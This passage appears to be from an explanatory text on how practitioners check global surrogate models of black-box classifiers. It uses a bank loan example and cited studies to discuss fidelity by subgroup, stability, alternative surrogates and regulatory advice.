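*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which people made decisions with the help of an AI system. Explanations improved people's decisions about whether hotel reviews were deceptive. When people judged whether a text was positive or negative, most types of explanation added almost nothing to what they could already work out. Neither experiment, as the reanalysis describes them, tested a global surrogate, but a surrogate's usefulness should also depend on whether it adds to what people can already work out. A tree that shows loan officers only that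 high debts are risky may be faithful to the model and still not improve their decisions.

Readers' approval is also a poor guide to fidelity. In a study of fake-review detection, *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) found that explanations faithful to the model risked seeming opaque or arbitrary to users. Explanations that resembled the way people explain things to each other struck users as useful and persuasive, but may have little connection to what the model did. The study did not examine global surrogates, so it too is indirect evidence. It suggests that user studies of surrogates should measure whether people can predict the black box's behaviour, because asking whether they like an explanation could favour a misleading one.

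## How practitioners check a surrogate

The bank's surrogate tree fails for self-employed applicants, but nothing in the tree shows this, so the people who build such a tree have to look for failures before anyone relies on it. Most checks involve running the black box on more cases and comparing its answers with the surrogate's. It makes sense to check the fit first, because a tree's structure isn't worth interpreting if its answers don't match the black box's.

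| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity on held-out data | A poor fit overall | A poor fit in a small group |
| Fidelity by named subset | A poor fit in any group on the list | Groups that nobody listed |
| Fidelity by leaf | Rules in the tree that are often wrong | Groups that the tree spreads over several leaves |
| A tree fitted to the surrogate's errors | Bad subsets that nobody listed | Subsets that are tiny or hard to describe |
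| Refitting on resampled data | Splits that depend on chance | A wrong feature that the algorithm picks every time |
| Surrogates of other types | Conclusions that come from the surrogate's form | Mistakes that all the types share |
| Changing an input and querying f | Features that f ignores or that the surrogate omits | Effects that need several inputs to change at once |

None of these checks uses real outcomes. To support a claim about which applicants repay their loans, practitioners must also compare the surrogate with a model trained on actual repayments, as in Distill-and-Compare.

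### Checking the fit

Suppose the bank kept its 1,000 applications out of the surrogate's training data. The tree agrees with the model on 933 of them, with a sampling error of about 1.5 percentage points either way. The bank should compare this 93.3% with the score of a trivial surrogate. If its model approves 537 of the applicants, a surrogate that approved everyone would score 53.7%, so the tree has learned a good deal about the model. For the intensive-care model that predicted survival for 96% of patients, a surrogate with 93.3% fidelity would have done worse than one that predicted survival for everyone.

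Comparing fidelity on the surrogate's training cases with fidelity on new cases can also suggest how to improve the surrogate. A tree that fits its training cases well but new cases badly probably had too little data, while one that fits both badly is probably too simple. Ideally, the test cases are also new to the black box, since it may treat cases it has memorised differently.

The next step is to calculate fidelity for every group that readers might draw conclusions about. If the model also returns a score, such as the chance of repayment from 0 to 100, the table should show agreement, absolute error and R-squared side by side. The scores used for this table are made up.

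| Subset | Cases | Agreement | Average absolute error in the score | R-squared for f's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1,000 | 93.3% | 6.3 points | 0.77 |
| Salaried | 900 | 97% | 5 points | 0.88 |
| Salaried, with high incomes and low debts | 200 | 100% | 4 points | −0.56 |
| Self-employed | 100 | 60% | 18 points | −0.21 |

The surrogate's serious problem is with self-employed applicants, for whom all three measures are poor. R-squared is lowest for salaried applicants with high incomes and low debts, but the surrogate gets every decision about them right. The model gives all of them nearly the same score, so an error of a few points is enough to make R-squared negative.

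The bank should also report each group's approval rate under both the model and the tree, because errors in one direction distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the model approves 54% of salaried and 50% of self-employed applicants, while the tree approves 53% and 70%. The model slightly favours salaried applicants, but anyone who saw only the tree would conclude that the model strongly favours the self-employed.

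Small groups make these figures uncertain. The standard error of an agreement rate F measured on n cases is

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}.$$

For 60% agreement on 100 cases, the standard error is 4.9 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%. The bank can be sure that the tree fits the self-employed worse than the salaried, since the 37-point difference is more than seven times its standard error. But it can't tell whether the tree disagrees with the model on a third of the self-employed or half. With six agreements in ten cases, the interval would run from 26% to 88%, and the bank would learn almost nothing.

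To estimate fidelity to within five points either way, the bank would need about 370 self-employed applicants. These are easier to find than applicants for a test of the model's accuracy, because measuring fidelity doesn't require knowing who repaid. The bank can use last month's applications, even though their outcomes won't be known for years.

### Finding bad subsets that nobody named

A surrogate tree already divides the data into subsets, namely its leaves. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, define fidelity at a leaf as the estimated probability that the black box gives the same prediction as the leaf. Their tool answers what-if questions by reasoning over a decision tree, and they treat the answers as explanations of a black box only if the tree's fidelity is high enough. A figure for each leaf is useful because a person who reads a single rule wants to know how often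 that rule is right. The bank's three leaves might look like this:

| Rule | Prediction | Cases | Fidelity at the leaf | Fidelity for self-employed applicants there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debts above 40% of income | Reject | 300 | 94.7% | 13 of 20 |
| Lower debts, income below €25,000 | Reject | 150 | 92.7% | 7 of 10 |
| Lower debts, income of at least €25,000 | Approve | 550 | 92.7% | 40 of 70 |

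Fidelity looks acceptable in every leaf, although the tree's predictions differ from the model's for 40% of self-employed applicants. The tree never splits on type of employment, so each leaf mixes these applicants with a much larger number of salaried ones. Checking fidelity by leaf therefore doesn't replace checking it by group.

To find groups that nobody thought to check, an analyst can train a second, shallow tree to predict the surrogate's errors. The tree's target is the absolute difference between f and g, which for decisions is 1 where they disagree and 0 where they agree. The analyst should give the tree every available feature, including those that the surrogate left out and those that the model doesn't use, such as sex.

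In the bank's data, the squared error of predicting the same disagreement rate for everyone is 1,000 × 0.067 × 0.933, or 62.5. Splitting on type of employment reduces it to 50.2, while splitting at the surrogate tree's debt threshold reduces it only to 62.4. The error tree would therefore split on employment rather than debt, even if the analyst had never suspected that employment mattered.

A search like this overestimates disagreement in the subsets it finds. If a surrogate disagreed with its model on 6.7% of cases in every subset, and an analyst checked 200 separate subsets of 50 cases each, there would be about a two-thirds chance that at least one subset had nine or more disagreements (at least 18%) by luck. The analyst should therefore write down the rule that defines the suspicious subset, collect new cases that satisfy it, and measure fidelity again. Only the second measurement gives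 a fair estimate. If real cases are scarce, the analyst can set some aside before the search.

The error tree can't isolate a subset smaller than its minimum leaf size, or one defined by a feature that isn't in the data. It may also fail when a surrogate fits everyone about equally badly, although the surrogate's low overall fidelity will then reveal the problem.

### Refitting the surrogate

A surrogate tree can pass every test of fit even when its structure depends on chance. At each step, the algorithm chooses the split with the best score. When two candidates score almost equally, the sample determines which one it chooses, and a different choice near the top of the tree changes the splits below it.

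The simplest test is to draw 100 new training sets from the original one, sampling with replacement, and grow a tree on each. Suppose debt is the first split in 97 of the bank's trees, but income is the second split in only 58, and years in the current job replaces it in the others. The bank could then report that debt is the tree's most reliable feature, but it shouldn't rely on the €25,000 income threshold.

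Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, worked out how much data a stable split needs. Write Δ for the observed difference in score between the best split and a rival, and σ for the standard deviation of the contributions that individual cases make to this difference. In a second sample of n cases, the difference would vary around Δ with variance 2σ²/n, because both samples contain noise. To keep the chance that the rival wins next time below α, the analyst needs

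$$n > \frac{2 z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where z is 1.645 if α is 5%. If σ is 0.5 and Δ is 0.01, this comes to about 13,500 cases. If Δ is only 0.001, it comes to 1.35 million. Since there are usually many rivals, the method adds up their chances of winning and keeps the total below α.

Few datasets have a million cases, so Zhou and his coauthors made artificial ones by adding a little random noise to real cases, and had the black box label them. In one simulation they trained a random forest and copied it 100 times with decision trees, with a limit of 10,000, 100,000 or a million artificial cases per split. They got the same structure every time only when the limit was a million. The trees agreed with the forest on about 95% of cases on average, and raising the limit didn't significantly change that figure. A fidelity score therefore can't test whether a surrogate's structure is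 stable.

They also applied the method to a forest trained on 836 people to diagnose severe depression from their answers to 88 questions. Even with up to 500,000 artificial patients per split, 14 of 100 repetitions produced tree structures that differed from the one found in the other 86.

*A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (Zhou, Xu and Hooker, 2022) presents a later version that also works for other types of surrogate. This version compares whole candidate surrogates instead of single splits. The researchers ran it with trees three levels deep on two breast-cancer datasets, one of mammograms and one of cell samples. They started with 1,000 artificial cases and allowed up to 100,000.

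| Dataset | Most common tree, with 1,000 artificial cases | Most common tree, after stabilising |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 44 of 100 repetitions | 100 of 100 |
| Cell samples | 11 of 100 repetitions | 94 of 100 |

An analyst who grew a single tree from 1,000 artificial cases on the cell data would be very unlikely to get the same tree again. The 2018 method also failed to produce a stable tree on these data. One likely reason is that the tree's features include the radius, perimeter and area of cell nuclei, which measure almost the same thing.

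This also shows the limit of the test. With enough cases, the algorithm will choose radius over perimeter every time because radius fits slightly better, but that doesn't show that the forest relies on radius. A surrogate that uses temperature to copy a model of the seasons could also be perfectly stable. Resampling wouldn't reveal the bank's problem either, as nearly all of the 100 trees would probably leave out years of accounts. Both papers on stabilising also hold the black box fixed, so they don't show whether retraining it on new data would lead to a different tree. This matters when drawing conclusions about the world, though not when drawing conclusions about one particular model.

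The result of a stability test depends on what counts as the same tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker require the same feature at every split but ignore the thresholds. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), the paper behind the diabetes tree, uses a stricter measure, the share of corresponding nodes with both the same feature and the same threshold. The share was 67% for the paper's own method, using 20,000 artificial cases, and 25% for an older method.

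*Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation* (Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues, 2023) ignores the features and compares how two trees group the cases, using the Rand index. This is the share of pairs of cases that both trees put in the same leaf or both put in different leaves. If two trees each split 1,000 cases in two but put 50 of them on different sides, they disagree about 50 × 950 pairs out of 499,500, so the index is 0.90. The index rises with the number of leaves, and two unrelated trees with 16 equal leaves would score about 0.88 by chance. Herbinger and her coauthors therefore compare only trees with the same number of leaves.

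### Trying other types of surrogate

Refitting can't reveal mistakes caused by using a tree as the surrogate. To find those, the analyst can train other types of surrogate and see which conclusions stay the same. Zhou and colleagues did this with the mammogram data, using a tree, a short list of if-then rules and a simple formula. All three relied on much the same features, such as an irregular shape and an age of 60 or over.

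*Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* recommends the same kind of comparison for surrogates of slow computer simulations. The 2025 paper also suggests rerunning the original simulation at selected points.

For the bank, an additive model might show that the score rises gradually with income between €15,000 and €40,000. This would support the conclusion that income matters, but not that the bank requires €25,000. The threshold would appear because the tree had to represent a slope with a single step.

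Agreement between different types of surrogate is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all learn from the same predictions on the same cases. If two features are nearly interchangeable, every surrogate may rely on the one the model doesn't use. No surrogate can use a feature that the analyst left out, such as years of accounts.

### Changing an input and querying the model

The most direct way to test a claim about a feature is to change that feature and run the black box again. The bank could take the applicants whom the tree rejects for their debts and lower those debts to 35% of income. The tree now predicts approval for those who earn at least €25,000. If the model approves nine in ten of the salaried applicants but only one in ten of the self-employed, the bank has found that the debt rule holds for most salaried applicants and mostly fails for the self-employed. It could then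 add two years of accounts to the self-employed applications. The tree doesn't use accounts, so its predictions can't change. If the model's decisions do change, the model uses a feature that the tree omits.

Such changes can create applicants who could not exist, for example by lowering someone's debts without lowering their monthly repayments. The model's answer may then be meaningless for real applicants. *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* warns that, when inputs are closely linked, unrealistic combinations can lead to physically impossible explanations. The usual precautions are to change linked inputs together and to stay within values that occur among similar cases.

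These precautions make it harder to recognise a stand-in, because they keep correlated features from varying separately. Changing one feature slightly may be a reasonable compromise. When two standardised features have a correlation of 0.95, one still varies by about 0.3 of a standard deviation among cases with the same value of the other, so the analyst can change one feature by that much without leaving the range of ordinary cases. This works if the model's output changes smoothly, but the output of a tree-based model may not change until the feature crosses a threshold.

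Changing one input at a time can also make a model seem to ignore a feature that it uses. Suppose the bank approves anyone who has either a guarantor or a house as security. For applicants with both, removing one doesn't change the decision, but removing both does. An analyst who suspects this has to change inputs in pairs, which soon requires many queries. The bank could also run a planted-flaw test to learn whether its whole procedure would catch a serious problem.

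### Simplicity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate that fails a check usually forces a choice between keeping it simple, making it more faithful and applying it to fewer cases. Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest treating some of these as fixed requirements and seeing what is possible for the rest. For instance, an analyst might fix the number of features and the minimum fidelity, then ask how much of the data a surrogate could cover. The bank has at least four options:

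| Surrogate | Leaves | Applicants covered | Fidelity for those applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt rule alone | 2 | 100% | 80.5% |
| Original tree | 3 | 100% | 93.3% |
| Original tree, for salaried applicants only | 3 | 90% | 97% |
| Tree with a separate branch for the self-employed | 5 | 100% | 96.3% |

The last row assumes that two leaves based on years of accounts raise agreement for the self-employed to 90%. This five-leaf tree is probably the best choice for a customer-service team, since it is still easy to read. If the model treated a dozen kinds of applicant differently, a tree with a branch for each might be too long to use, and it would be better to cover fewer applicants.

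### More queries

If a surrogate had too little data, practitioners can query the black box where data are sparse. Bastani and colleagues do this much as Trepan does. Before splitting a leaf, they generate new cases that satisfy all the conditions leading to it. The older method in their stability test generated cases from the whole feature distribution and threw away those that did not reach the leaf. If one case in 1,000 reaches a leaf, getting 1,000 usable cases that way would take a million attempts.

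They compared their trees with trees that CART, a standard algorithm, built from the original training cases alone. Their trees were more faithful on held-out data in all 12 comparisons, but the gains varied. Fidelity was 0.900, compared with 0.818 for CART, for a random forest that classified prostate-cancer patients. These are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found. For a forest that diagnosed skin diseases, the scores were 0.970 and 0.967.

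More queries don't improve the original model, and the forest that the diabetes tree approximates had an F1 score of only 0.24 for the patients' real diagnoses. Extra queries also don't help a surrogate that is too simple. The bank's tree has only three leaves, so it can't add a split on years of accounts, however many applications the bank invents. Repeating the records of the self-employed isn't a reliable remedy either, as the attempts to rebalance real datasets showed.

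### Separate models for separate regions

Another remedy is to divide the data into regions and fit a simple model in each. Herbinger and colleagues tested this with trees that have a linear formula in every leaf. In one of their simulations, the slope for a feature x₂ depended on two other features and was −8, 0, 8 or 16 in four equally large regions. A single linear surrogate for this function would have a slope of 4, which is wrong in every region, and an R-squared of about 0.18. *Context-Adaptive Inference* uses the term "phantom populations" for averages like this, which describe nobody. Four linear formulas, one for each region, reproduce the function exactly.

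However, the algorithm has to find the right regions. Herbinger's team compared four algorithms, using each to approximate black boxes trained on data from this function. When approximating boosted trees under one setting, SLIM and GUIDE always produced four regions. MOB and CTree tended to split on x₂ itself, so they needed many more regions and still fitted less well.

Regions work badly when an effect changes gradually. In another simulation, the slope of one feature rose steadily with the value of another. A single linear formula would have an R-squared of about 0.85 for this function. Two regions raised it to 0.96, but reaching 0.999 took about 16, which is a lot to read for a function with three features. For such data, the paper recommends at least comparing the result with an additive model that includes a few terms for pairs of features. MOB and CTree also gave more stable regions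 than SLIM and GUIDE in this simulation.

Loibl (2023), one of the same researchers, reached similar conclusions in an earlier master's thesis, *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models*. Loibl also applied the four algorithms to life-insurance data and found that the choice between them mattered less as the trees grew deeper.

Loibl also discusses a bias that could affect the bank. Algorithms that try every possible split, as SLIM does, tend to favour features with many possible thresholds. Income can be split in hundreds of places and type of employment in only one, so income is more likely to look useful by chance. The other three algorithms reduce this bias by choosing the feature with a statistical test before they look for a threshold.

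### A small set of local models

An analyst can also fit hundreds of local surrogates and keep a few that work for many cases, rather than dividing the data first. Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, build this smaller set by adding one model at a time. One version of their method always adds the model that brings the most new cases within a chosen error tolerance. The resulting set is guaranteed to cover at least 63% as many cases as the best possible set of the same size, and in their experiments it came close to the best.

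On several datasets, about five local models matched the black box as closely as the full set of 500 did. On census data about income, a single linear model for everyone had a lower average error on new cases than the full set of local models. (The paper calls average error "fidelity", so lower values are better.) But the single model came within the tolerance for only about 60% of people, a smaller share than the small sets of local models reached.

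Coverage can be misleading because a case counts as covered if any model in the set fits it. If a bank only approves or rejects, one model that always approves and another that always rejects would together cover every applicant without explaining any decision. Someone has to choose a new applicant's model before seeing the bank's decision. Seppäläinen and his coauthors use the model assigned to the most similar training case, which they acknowledge has obvious limitations. Their tests on new cases use this rule, so the results are more informative than the coverage figures. An applicant would also need to understand why she was matched with one model and another applicant with a different one.

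### Narrowing the claim or dropping the surrogate

The simplest remedy is to keep the surrogate and claim less for it. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) argues that a surrogate's explanations are meaningful only where the surrogate is accurate. The bank could label its tree "salaried applicants only" and print the 97% beside it. This works because anyone can tell whether an applicant is salaried. A label such as "valid for typical applicants" would be useless because no one could tell which applicants it covered.

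If the tree fits the model well but its structure changes from sample to sample, the bank can still use it to predict what the model will do, without making any claim about which features matter.

If the surrogate fails the checks on both fit and structure, the bank should drop it. The bank can then answer questions about individual applicants by querying the model directly, or look for a readable model to replace it.

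### Official advice and actual practice

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks for much less than this in its published advice. In a table of explanation methods in *Annexe 3*, the ICO describes R-squared as a good measure of how closely a surrogate approximates the original model. It acknowledges a trade-off that seems unavoidable, since a surrogate has to be simple enough to understand but complex enough to represent the model. The table's entry on surrogates doesn't mention fidelity by subgroup, stability or held-out data.

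According to the same table, partial dependence plots may mislead when a feature has different effects in different parts of the data, because averaging hides the differences. A surrogate's overall R-squared can mislead for the same reason. The bank's surrogate has an R-squared of 0.77 overall but −0.21 for the self-employed. The ICO also suggests that surrogates can help to expose bias, but the bank's tree would make a model that slightly favours salaried applicants look like one that strongly favours the self-employed. An organisation that uses a surrogate to look for bias needs to compare approval rates and fidelity by group, whatever the overall R-squared.

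According to a banner above the table, the Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025 and its data protection provisions are now in force. It is unclear whether the ICO has revised its advice on surrogates since then, whether any other regulator asks for fidelity by subgroup, or how often practitioners run these checks.
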